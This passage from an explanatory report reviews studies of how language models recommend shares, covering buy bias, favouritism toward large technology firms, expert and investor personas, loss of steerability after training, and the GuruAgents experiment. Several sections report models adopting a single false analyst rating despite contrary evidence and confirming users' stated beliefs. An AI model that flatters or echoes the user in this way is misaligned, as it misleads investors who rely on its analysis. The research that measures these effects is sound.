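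The absolute scores for technology also do not show whether a model was buying or selling. They were 0.90 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.61 for Qwen3, 0.50 for Gemini, 0.44 for Mistral and 0.39 for GPT-4.1. Technology had the highest score of any sector only for DeepSeek-V3. With the signed score, Lee and colleagues report a common lean toward technology.

The evidence for the size effect has two limits. Even the companies in the smallest quarter are large enough for the S&P 500, so the experiment can't show how models treat truly small ones. The researchers chose well-known companies because models are more likely to make things up about companies they know little about. Also, one model wrote all the arguments, and it may have written more convincing reasons to buy the companies it knew best, even though every argument included the same 5% figure.

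In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave four Qwen models pairs of companies from a set of about 150 US firms and asked which was the better investment, without providing arguments for either. They presented each pair three times in each order and used the probability of the chosen ticker to measure the model's confidence.

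Confidence rose most clearly with market capitalisation, the number of shares, free cash flow and enterprise value, which is roughly the price of the whole business including its debt. The links with the study's profitability measures, which include earnings yield, were weaker and less consistent. When the prompts asked about a company's fundamentals, the correlation between free cash flow and confidence was between 0.50 and 0.57. A value investor would compare free cash flow with the price, but the study used the total amount, which tends to be higher for big companies.

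A company's industry explained 52% to 67% of the variation in confidence. Sorting about 150 companies into 27 industries would explain around 17% by chance, but the rest suggests that these models judged companies partly by their industry.

### Models rarely say "sell"

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 bought nearly everything in the balanced test, and models from 2026 lean towards buying too. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them technology companies, from February to November 2026. "Sell" made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same date, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall.

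Someone might ask three models in the hope of getting three opinions. Zhang estimates how many independent opinions they are worth from ρ, the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of models = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.96, the three models are equivalent to about 1.03 independent models. Their majority answer was right 59.9% of the time about a month later, compared with 64.9% for a majority of three independent models with the same average accuracy.

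The 0.96 correlation largely follows from the models' agreement, since two models that both say "buy" on the same stock on the same day must be right or wrong together. That agreement comes from a small part of the data. A "hold" didn't count as a call, and all three models said "buy" or "sell" on only 189 occasions, while the ledger has more than 3,300 combinations of stock and date with a known outcome. DeepSeek therefore made most of its frequent "sell" calls when at least one of the other models made no call.

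People also lean towards "buy". Zhang made manual calls on these stocks too, and 830 of the 833 were "buy". In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) took 8,868 professional analyst reports from Yahoo Finance. Of these, 72% had bullish ratings and only 26 reports had bearish ones. A model that learns from such text could easily learn to recommend buying, though neither study tests this.

### What happens when the evidence points the other way

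Lee and colleagues tested whether evidence could overturn a model's usual choice by adding arguments against it to the prompt. When every argument opposed that choice, the models nearly always reversed it. They reversed it far less often when the prompt also included some support for it, even though the opposing arguments always outnumbered the supporting ones. In one example from the paper, a model was given one argument for buying the oilfield company Halliburton and two for selling it, each worth 5%, and still chose to buy.

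Stronger arguments also had a limited effect. A second test kept the number of arguments on each side equal but included a larger predicted price change in those against the model's choice. Even when the predicted change was 5% in the supporting arguments and 15% in the opposing ones, most of the models reversed fewer than 60% of their decisions. Models with a stronger initial lean were generally less likely to reverse their decisions.

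These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and Lee and colleagues warn that their design may not work on reasoning models, which think through a problem before they answer. Many current models can notice the imbalance and add up the percentages, so the stubbornness may well be smaller now, at least when the arguments include numbers that are easy to add.

Hu and Zhao studied a different influence, the opinion of a human analyst. Their reports average about 4,000 tokens, and the first sentence states the analyst's rating. They asked 18 models, by their count, for their own rating of each company, with that sentence in place, removed or altered to give a false rating:

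| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Agreed with false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |

The first column is high because the rest of the report still supports the analyst's view. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so its own view could have matched a false rating at most that often. The last column therefore shows that one false sentence raised its agreement with the false rating by at least 21 percentage points, even though thousands of words of analysis contradicted that sentence. Across all the models, agreement with the false rating ranged from 11% to 60% and was not strongly related to model size.

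Models gained little by following the analysts. The analysts' ratings matched later returns about 33% of the time, and most models that were given these ratings matched returns about as often. Hu and Zhao had labelled 30% of the outcomes bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words raised GPT-4's score to 35.9% and the best model's to 37.7%, both still below 40%.

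So a model's view can persist despite better arguments against it, yet change in response to a single sentence of opinion. Someone who pastes an analyst's report into a prompt with no other instruction can expect the answer to lean toward the analyst's rating.

### Does the default follow the crowd?

The models did not follow the crowd in every test. Lee and colleagues found that all six models sided more often with contrarian arguments (that a recent price trend will reverse) than with momentum arguments (that it will continue). Each kind of argument supported buying as often as selling, so a general preference for buying could not decide the outcome. The preference for contrarian arguments was strongest for Qwen3 and only marginal for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

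The portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected leaned toward momentum. In a talk summarised by Princeton (2026), the finance researcher Clifton Green also reported that models asked to rank stocks by expected return rely strongly on past returns, and that changing the prompt reduces this reliance only modestly.

The findings can both be true, because agreeing with a case for an unpopular share is a different task from suggesting one. Lee and colleagues supplied the arguments and asked which side was more convincing. Their instructions for writing the arguments described the contrarian view as one that emphasises value, which may have made the contrarian arguments better. When a model has to name companies itself, those whose shares have recently risen a lot are probably easier for it to recall.

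### Is popularity the reason?

Lee and colleagues attribute the size effect to popularity. They argue that models form stronger views of larger companies because these companies appear more often and in more detail in the training text. But they didn't measure the training text, and large companies differ from small ones in other ways too.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests 22 models on multiple-choice questions and defines popularity bias as choosing a popular option over a less popular correct one. This definition requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for shares, so it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers Microsoft to a small manufacturer is biased or right.

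One rival explanation is that models have better information about large companies. A cautious investor could reasonably prefer a business that is easier to understand, and would want a wider margin of safety for an obscure one. But better information should make a model more consistent both in buying some large companies and in selling others. The two scores used by Lee and colleagues allow a rough check, though they come from different versions of the study. GPT-4.1 was almost as consistent about the smallest companies as about the largest, with absolute scores of 0.40 and 0.43, but it slightly favoured buying the largest and selling the smallest. Better information doesn't explain that pattern well. It could explain DeepSeek-V3's pattern, since both of its scores were lower for smaller companies.

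Large companies may also be better businesses. Many became large by being profitable, and a model given balanced arguments could sensibly use that to decide. But profitability was only weakly linked to confidence in the Qwen models, which suggests this is not the full explanation. Neither experiment required a model to compare the quality of a business with its price.

Past returns are harder to rule out. A share that has risen for years also has a high market capitalisation, a good record and a lot of press coverage. Green's results suggest that models use past returns when given them. The preference for contrarian arguments is some evidence that models don't simply buy whatever has gone up, but it doesn't show what they rely on when they pick freely.

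Carlin and colleagues come closest to measuring attention, and conclude that it is the main driver of the recommendations. Companies in the models' portfolios averaged 156,800 news articles, against 16,500 for the average company in a large financial database. This comparison can't separate attention from size, because the average listed company is far smaller than NVIDIA and gets less coverage for that reason alone. Still, the conclusion is consistent with Malthouse and colleagues' finding that search volume predicted which consumer brands models recommended.

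Models may also favour technology stocks because they favour AI as a field, which would help NVIDIA regardless of its size. When Trabelsi and colleagues asked models for the best sectors, asset classes and themes "right now", rather than for companies, the models often listed artificial intelligence.

Popularity probably explains part of the models' preference for large companies, but the evidence that this preference exists is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. A better test would compare companies of similar size, profitability and past returns that differ in how much people write about them. Hiding the names would also help, because a preference based on reputation should then shrink.

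### Meme stocks

No published study appears to show that models recommend meme stocks by default. They plausibly might, since meme stocks get a lot of attention and attention seems to influence which stocks models pick. CFA Institute (2026), the professional body for investment analysts, argues that models absorb the uneven coverage in their training text, including the intense discussion of meme stocks. It raises this as a concern but doesn't test whether models recommend these stocks by default.

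Most of the existing experiments could not have found them, because Lee and colleagues used long-standing members of the S&P 500 and Zhang used a fixed list of large companies. Open requests are more informative, and the favourites reported from those are large, successful technology companies. NVIDIA attracts enormous attention, but it is also enormously profitable. Carlin and colleagues counted news coverage, which is different from enthusiasm on a forum.

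*Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs* (Sabat, 2026) compares human and AI replies to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where many meme stocks became famous. Each post already argues for a particular company, so the study concerns how a model responds to someone else's pick rather than which stocks it would choose itself. In InvestorPlace's *I Asked ChatGPT for 10 Meme Stocks to Buy*, ChatGPT listed meme stocks, but only because the request named the category.

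## What do framing and expert personas change in an answer?

A stance or persona changes an answer because a model generates each word based on all the text before it. It can change which facts the model mentions, how the model weighs them, the tone and the final choice, but it gives the model no knowledge beyond what it states. In experiments, expert personas have changed the character of answers more reliably than their accuracy. Irrelevant images have changed models' investment choices while barely affecting their estimates.

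### How added words change the probabilities

A model's probability for any answer is *conditional* on the prompt, meaning it depends on what the prompt contains. Adding "as a value investor would" changes the text from which the model predicts the answer, while the numbers it learned in training stay the same.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, describes the effect:

P(answer | task, stance) ∝ P(answer | task) × P(stance | task, answer)

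The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the default probability of the answer. The second is how likely the stance's wording is to appear with that answer in text. A base model that has learned the patterns in its training text should behave roughly as if it multiplied these factors, although it doesn't actually do so. Post-training makes this approximation less accurate.

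Take the earlier example of three possible first picks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writers are four times as likely to mention value investing when they recommend Deere as when they recommend the other two:

| First pick | Default | Link with value investing | With the stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 50% | 1 | 31% |
| Microsoft | 30% | 1 | 19% |
| Deere | 20% | 4 | 50% |

Deere is now the most likely pick, a change that no temperature setting could make. The 4 reflects what people have written about the company, not a valuation by the model, and it would be the same if the share price had doubled since they wrote it.

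In a longer answer, the effect can build up. A value stance makes the model more likely to mention debt in its first paragraph, and the model then predicts the rest of the answer partly from that paragraph. A conclusion that follows a discussion of debt will probably be more cautious. The tone can also change while the conclusion stays the same, so an answer can sound like a value investor's without reaching the conclusion a value investor would.

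Adding words to a prompt can also bring out knowledge that the default answer leaves unused. In the study by Malthouse and colleagues, mentioning a hobbyist's needs brought out knowledge about Craftsman drills. But calling a model an expert won't supply the right figure for a company's debt if the model never learned it or learned one that is now out of date.

### When training makes a model hard to steer

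Telling a model to take a stance works only if the model can still adopt it, and post-training can reduce this ability, called *steerability*. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a disagreement and tested how well they could still take the other side.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, which made 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They held back just over half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

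When the prompt named no side, the copies trained on example answers soon chose the side they were trained on for nearly all the new questions. Dierking and colleagues call this *default collapse*, meaning a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. It happened for both sides of all six dimensions, even where the original model had leaned the other way.

The copies also became harder to steer. The steering prompts described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it, even if it would otherwise recommend the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for each side. The original models were highly steerable, but the share of steerable questions fell as training continued, whether by imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning. When steering failed, the model gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested.

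A model might fail in this way because it can't identify which answer fits the other side, or because it can but gives the trained answer anyway. To separate these causes, the researchers showed the model a description of one side and asked which answer expressed it. They call success on this test *recognition*. In most steering failures, the model also failed at recognition. In fewer cases, it identified the right answer but didn't give it when told to.

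The researchers then trained the final Llama copies further on recognition questions alone. After a few training steps, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. A developer could therefore give a model a strong default and still keep it steerable.

The models may not have lost the knowledge. A question counted as recognised only if the model was right about both sides, so guessing would succeed on about a quarter of questions. A score near zero suggests that the model gave the trained answer regardless of the prompt, which looks more like a learned response than missing knowledge. The quick recovery supports the same interpretation. Dierking and colleagues also caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have directly improved the other.

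The multiple-choice scoring is another reason for caution. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, but some copies had learned to write out whole answers and rarely produced either letter. For three of the copies trained by imitation, the two letters together had almost no probability. Steerability also declined when the models answered in their own words, but later than in the multiple-choice test. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

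The formula for preference training helps to explain the default collapse. If one of two replies has a reward Δ higher than the other, training multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β), where β is again the penalty for moving away from the base model. With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148, which turns even odds into 99.3% to 0.7%. A slight majority among raters can therefore produce a nearly unanimous default. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why a model would do worse when a prompt explicitly requests the other side. That loss of steerability must come from the effect of training on some prompts carrying over to others.

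Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided to isolate its effect. They say it isn't meant to describe commercial models, which developers train toward many goals at once. But they cite *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), which found released post-trained models less steerable than their base models across many tasks.

An investor could try a small version of the recognition test by giving a model two analyses of the same company, one that estimates the value of its future cash flows and one that extrapolates its share price, and asking which of them a value investor wrote. If the model answers correctly but never estimates a value when told to write as a value investor, it can recognize value investing but isn't applying it in its own analysis.

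### Expert personas on questions with a right answer

A common piece of prompting advice is to tell the model that it is an expert. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. It compared each model's accuracy with and without a sentence such as "You are an expert in biology", using 21,575 questions across 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

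Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none when it was given a fairly specific expert persona for each question, such as an expert in ancient history. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on, when the personas were very narrow, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation.

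The expert's field had little effect on accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared expert personas from the question's field with ones from related and unrelated fields, and each step toward the right field added only 0.2 percentage points. Each step toward a narrower specialty added 0.8 points, and each step up in education, from "uneducated" to a graduate degree, added 0.7. If the persona gave access to expertise, one would expect a much larger gap between personas from the right and wrong fields.

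Irrelevant details sometimes made the models much less accurate. The researchers gave the models one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, as in "Your favorite color is green." These details significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

Those figures are for the worst name or colour on each task, so they exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. Even if names had no real effect, the worst of 12 would usually score a little below the result with no name. But a separate analysis of all the names and colours found a significant average loss, so picking the worst doesn't explain all of the harm.

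By default, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones to irrelevant persona details such as names and colours. But models with 70 billion parameters or more became less sensitive to these details when told that irrelevant attributes must not affect their answers, or when they answered without a persona and then revised the answer with one. For smaller models, these remedies tended to make things worse.

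Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss of accuracy in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested six models and 12 personas on several benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version of an expert persona and 66.3% with the longest.

In one of their examples, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only a double one falls short, so the probability is 35/36. When told to act as a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3. The persona changed the text the model generated, but it can't have removed the model's knowledge of dice.

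The two studies' findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted the tasks on which accuracy changed significantly, while Hu and colleagues reported average accuracy. The personas also differed in length. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly used a single sentence, and Hu and colleagues found that longer descriptions lowered accuracy more. Length can't fully explain the difference, though, because even the shortest persona Hu and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Neither study supports adding a persona to improve factual accuracy, at least for models of that generation.

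### Expert personas on open questions

Personas affect answers more when a question has no single right answer. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, on which a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10 in eight categories. A detailed expert persona raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from text, 0.60 for science and engineering and 0.40 for reasoning, and it also raised them for writing and role-play. It lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

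A safety monitor persona had a larger effect, raising the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards. Here the longer description worked better, since the shortest one raised the rate by only 8.9 points.

Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the stage of training at which a model learns each ability. A base model learns facts from its training text, and a persona can interfere with recalling them. Post-training teaches tone, format and when to refuse, and a persona strengthens those habits. In their view, the science persona led the model to structure its answers in a way that the grading model rated higher, without adding new facts.

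The explanation fits the results for facts and refusals well, but it is less convincing for the categories in between. Science answers depend on factual knowledge as much as humanities answers do, yet one score rose and the other fell. Reasoning improved while mathematics got slightly worse. No obvious difference between these tasks explains why they belong in separate groups, so the researchers may have sorted some categories by their results.

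Results with mismatched personas also weaken the case that a persona's expertise improves answers. In two models trained on the worked reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, every persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the matching field did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models benefited from the extra text in the prompt, not from the identity it described.

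In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded several qualities of each answer separately, which can show differences that an overall score hides. They wrote 1,140 open questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question in four ways: with no role, with a general expert role, with a detailed role that software matched to the question, and with a detailed role that another model chose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

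| Quality | No role | General expert | Role matched by software | Role chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Up-to-date correctness | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Overall, as published | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

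The overall scores differ by at most 0.04, but with the carefully chosen role, depth rose by 0.29 and clarity fell by 0.35. The answers were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a grading model may give higher scores to longer answers and professional vocabulary, so the gain in depth could partly reflect a more expert-sounding style. Accuracy, which matters more for a financial figure, didn't improve.

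Whether a role helped depended on the type of question. On the 850 advice questions, answers with the chosen role scored slightly higher than answers with no role (4.40 against 4.38), but on the 284 explanation questions, answers with no role scored higher (4.44 against 4.32). Roles helped in medicine and psychology, where people tend to value caution and structured guidance. In finance, answers with no role scored highest overall. One finance question was how higher interest rates bring down inflation, which calls for a plain explanation more than a specialist's manner.

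### What this means for an investment persona

The studies' findings are mostly consistent if each part of a task is considered separately. A persona rarely improves recall or calculation and sometimes harms them. It does change an answer's tone, format, level of caution and choice of considerations, which helps when the user wants those changes.

In investment analysis, an expert persona probably won't make a model's figure for a company's debt more accurate, or its discounting more reliable. It could well make the model mention debt when it otherwise wouldn't, discuss what might go wrong, and write in the style of a professional memo. That helps a reader who wants a list of things to check, but the professional language can also make a wrong figure look better researched than it is.

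None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, and none asked a model to value a company. A persona may reduce accuracy less in newer models, but it may also help less if they already give careful, well-structured answers without being told to. The general advice to separate facts from manner is safer to rely on than any particular number from these experiments. A user can supply the company's accounts in the prompt and use the stance only to tell the model how to read them.

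### Irrelevant images changed the choice but not the estimate

Framing can also affect a decision without the user intending it. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested this with an investment game. Eight OpenAI models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families, each played 100 rounds of six choices between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. At the start of each round, the computer made the stock either good (a 75% chance of a gain) or bad (a 25% chance).

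The model didn't know which type it had, but it saw the stock's result after every choice and could learn from it. After n results, of which k were gains, the correct probability that the stock is good is

p = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

Each choice can be checked against the option with the higher expected payout. The stock's expected payout is 10p − 5 dollars, which is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%. After one gain, p is 75% and the stock's expected payout is $2.50, so the bond is still better. After two gains in a row, p is 90% and the expected payout is $4, so the stock is better.

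Before each choice, the model saw one of 691 images and described the events or memories the image brought to mind. The images ranged from happy scenes to distressing ones, and ten people had rated how positive each was. Zheng told the models that the images were unrelated to the investment.

The models still bought the stock more often after positive images. Zheng ranked the images from most negative to most positive and divided them into ten equal groups. The share of stock choices rose by 1.68 percentage points with each step up, which Zheng scales to 16.8 points over ten steps. Only nine steps separate the lowest and highest groups, so the estimated difference between them is about 15 points. The raw averages range from just under 40% to about 52%. All of these differences are large for an image that contains no information about the stock.

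The models' stated probabilities rose by only 0.03 percentage points per step and stayed close to the correct values, averaging 49% when the correct average was 50%. A model could therefore judge the stock accurately and still choose differently because of a photograph.

Images don't explain the whole gap between the models' estimates and choices. The models bought the stock far more often than their own probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the images, renamed the assets "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", or told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability. Caution can't explain this, because a cautious investor would buy the stock less often than the 80% rule implies. The models also didn't need to buy the stock to learn about it, because they saw its result either way.

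The effect of the images seems to come from the text the models wrote about them. When models described the same image differently, more positive descriptions went with more stock purchases. Once Zheng accounted for how positive the description was, the image's own rating no longer had a significant effect. This fits how conditioning works, because the description stayed in the conversation and could influence the words that followed.

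The order of the questions mattered too. In the main experiment, the models estimated the probability later, after seeing a new result for the stock. When Zheng asked for it straight after the image, the image had a small but significant effect on the estimate as well. The effect on choices was stronger when a model reported low confidence. It was weaker but still present in the GPT-5.4 models, and the newest models may well be even less sensitive.

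In a related experiment, Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews and then had them play the game. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative reviews. Zheng changed the model rather than the prompt, but the result suggests that a general association between good news and taking risks can carry over from one subject to another.

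A stance in the prompt might change a model's recommendation from "buy" to "don't buy" without changing its estimate of the company's value, or change the estimate without changing the recommendation. Someone comparing prompts can ask for both to see which changed. They would still need to check whether the recommendation follows from the estimate, because telling Zheng's models to be consistent didn't make them consistent.

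### Does a stated stance invite agreement?

A user who states a stance may get agreement instead of analysis. Writing "I'm a value investor and this company looks cheap to me" shows which answer the user would welcome. The model can then list a low price-to-earnings ratio and a strong brand but leave out the company's shrinking sales.

*The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that investors can use chatbots in this way. In the experiment, 374 people made an investment decision with real money at stake. According to LeCompte's summary, *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, they chose between a standard exchange-traded fund, a matching fund selected on environmental and social grounds, and cash. They first chose knowing only the names of the investments, then reconsidered with a search engine, a chatbot or no extra source.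 The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash but didn't show the model's name.

Damm and colleagues had induced certain beliefs in the participants beforehand. Participants with the chatbot were able to confirm and strengthen these beliefs, even though the chatbot wasn't biased. Because the beliefs came from the experiment, participants probably didn't have good reasons for them from their own experience. The researchers attribute the result to how people used the chatbot, since a user can word a request so that the answer supports what they want to believe.

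Access to the chatbot also made people more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested than a search engine or no extra source did. The experiment suggests that they found investing less difficult and felt more confident in their choices. This could help someone who has avoided shares out of uncertainty, but it is a problem when the confidence comes from hearing one's own view repeated.

The wording of a question can slant the answer even when the model isn't flattering the user. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with tools that included Google, ChatGPT and an AI-assisted version of Bing. People's existing beliefs influenced their search terms, and the tools returned narrow results that matched those terms, which gave people less reason to change their minds. Even an accurate answer to "Why is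 this share undervalued?" will consist mostly of reasons to buy it.

This objection is strong against prompts that state a conclusion, but weaker against prompts that state a method. "Analyse this company as a value investor would" leaves the verdict open, since a value investor rejects most shares at most prices, whereas "Explain why a value investor would buy this company" assumes the verdict. The experiment by Damm and colleagues concerns beliefs that people wanted to confirm, so it applies more to the second wording than the first. Even the first can suggest an answer, however, if the user has already praised the company earlier in the conversation. As Hu and Zhao found with analysts' reports, a single sentence that states a rating can move a model's own rating toward it.

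One remedy is for users to leave out their own opinion and ask for the cases for and against buying. Leung and Urminsky found that broader searches made people more likely to update their beliefs. Users can also start a new conversation and state the opposite opinion about the same company. If the model agrees again, its verdict reflects the user's opinion rather than the company's accounts.

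## Does an investor persona move a model toward intrinsic value?

An investor persona can greatly change a model's stated attitude to risk. There is much less evidence that it leads a model to compare a share's price with what the business is worth. Most studies of investor personas have no neutral prompt for comparison. In the test closest to this question that has one, a value persona made little difference on average.

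### Stated attitudes to risk

The clearest shift comes from a questionnaire. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) gave three models from 2024 the seven questions that the US broker Charles Schwab uses to profile customers. Two ask how long the money will stay invested. The other five measure risk tolerance, for example by asking what the investor would do after a loss.

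The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor." The other versions changed only that first sentence, and each version ran 100 times. These are the average risk scores, where a higher score means more tolerance for risk:

| Investor described in the first sentence | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
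| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

One word about risk appetite moved the scores by 24 to 30 points, while the three models' default scores differed by only 5. But this result is partly circular, because one question is directly about the investor's willingness to take risks, which the persona already specifies. The wealth rows are more informative because those prompts don't mention attitudes to risk, so the models must have inferred them from the description.

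The models also differed in how they filled in details that the prompt left open. GPT-4o's time-horizon score rose from 12.3 for a risk-averse investor to 17.8 for a risk-seeking one, while Gemini's fell from 18 to 10 and Llama's barely changed. Asking for a risk-seeking investor could therefore produce a long-term investor with one model and a short-term investor with another.

A questionnaire measures a model's self-description, not how it analyses a company. A model can answer that it would buy more after a fall in price without having valued anything. Value investing also does not correspond to a point on this scale, because a margin of safety depends on the gap between price and value, not on general risk tolerance.

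### GuruAgents: five famous investors choose shares

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *GuruAgents*, had personas choose actual shares. They built five agents, meaning models that can call software tools, and ran all of them on GPT-4o. Each prompt told the model that it was a well-known figure:

- Benjamin Graham, the founder of value investing
- Warren Buffett
- Joel Greenblatt, a hedge fund manager who ranks companies by a simple "Magic Formula"
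- Joseph Piotroski, an accounting scholar with a nine-point checklist of financial strength
- Edward Altman, a finance professor whose Z-score estimates the risk of bankruptcy

The agents chose stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on the NASDAQ exchange. They rebuilt their portfolios in each of the seven quarters from the last quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2025.

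The portfolios differed in ways that broadly fit the personas. The Buffett agent held a fairly concentrated portfolio and kept buying Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Piotroski agent replaced many of its holdings each quarter. Kim and colleagues report that the Piotroski and Altman agents tended to choose more value-oriented companies, based on balance-sheet strength or accounting tests.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the personas, because each prompt combined a role with quotations, a tone of voice, tools for calculating financial ratios and a formula for scoring companies. No agent had the tools and formula without the persona, and none had only the famous name. The experiment also had no neutral prompt, so it can't show what GPT-4o would have bought by default.

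This matters most for the Buffett agent, because models often recommend its favourite companies even without a persona. The persona may have failed to change the model's default answers. But the scoring formula could also have produced these picks, and Berkshire Hathaway itself held a large stake in Apple at the time.

### How little the formulas depend on price

The prompts, which Kim and colleagues print in full, show that most of the agents had little reason to look for cheap shares. The Buffett prompt includes Buffett's definition of intrinsic value as discounted cash, but its formula never forecasts a company's cash or discounts it. The main part of the formula is

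base score = 0.28 × return on equity + 0.22 × interest coverage + 0.18 × profit margin + 0.12 × asset turnover + 0.10 × valuation + 0.05 × current ratio + 0.05 × working capital ratio

Each measure is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Return on equity is profit divided by the value of the shareholders' stake as recorded in the accounts, and interest coverage is profit divided by the interest on debt. Only the valuation term, with a weight of 10%, depends on the share price.

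Suppose one company has top marks for everything except valuation, where it scores zero. Its base score is 0.90. A second company scores 0.8 on the other measures and is the cheapest in the group, so its base score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.82, which is lower than the expensive company's. The full formula then adds more points for quality and makes small adjustments, such as subtracting 0.05 if the price-to-earnings ratio is above 35.

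The other four formulas treat price very differently from one another:

| Agent | What the score measures | Where the share price enters |
|---|---|---|
| Graham | Liquidity, profitability, efficiency and interest coverage | Nowhere |
| Buffett | Mainly profitability and interest coverage | 10% of the base score, plus small adjustments |
| Greenblatt | Earnings yield and return on capital | Half of the ranking |
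| Piotroski | Nine yes-or-no tests of the accounts | Nowhere |
| Altman | Risk of bankruptcy | In two of the three versions, where a higher price improves the score |

Only the Greenblatt agent gives price a large role. The Graham prompt requires a margin of safety and gives the model a tool for valuation ratios, but its formula never uses them. The Altman agent can rank the more expensive of two otherwise identical companies higher, because a high market value makes bankruptcy look less likely. The other agents may well find financially sound companies, but those companies can cost far more than they are worth.

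GPT-4o may not have followed the formulas exactly either. The prompts tell it to do the analysis internally and return only the final table, so it apparently had to scale and weight the figures without writing out the steps. The Buffett formula also uses several measures, including the current ratio, that none of the tools listed in its prompt supplies. Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe the process as deterministic, with identical inputs always giving identical outputs.

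The concentrated Buffett portfolio is another sign of this. The prompt contains an instruction to include every eligible company in proportion to its score, but no test of eligibility. If 100 companies had an average score of 0.5, one with a perfect score of 1 would get only 2% of the money. GPT-4o probably left out many companies, and familiarity may have influenced which ones it kept.

### Checking the 42.2% return

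Kim and colleagues report that the Buffett agent earned 42.2% a year, compared with 29.4% for the NASDAQ-100, but other figures in the same table suggest the agent's true return was lower.

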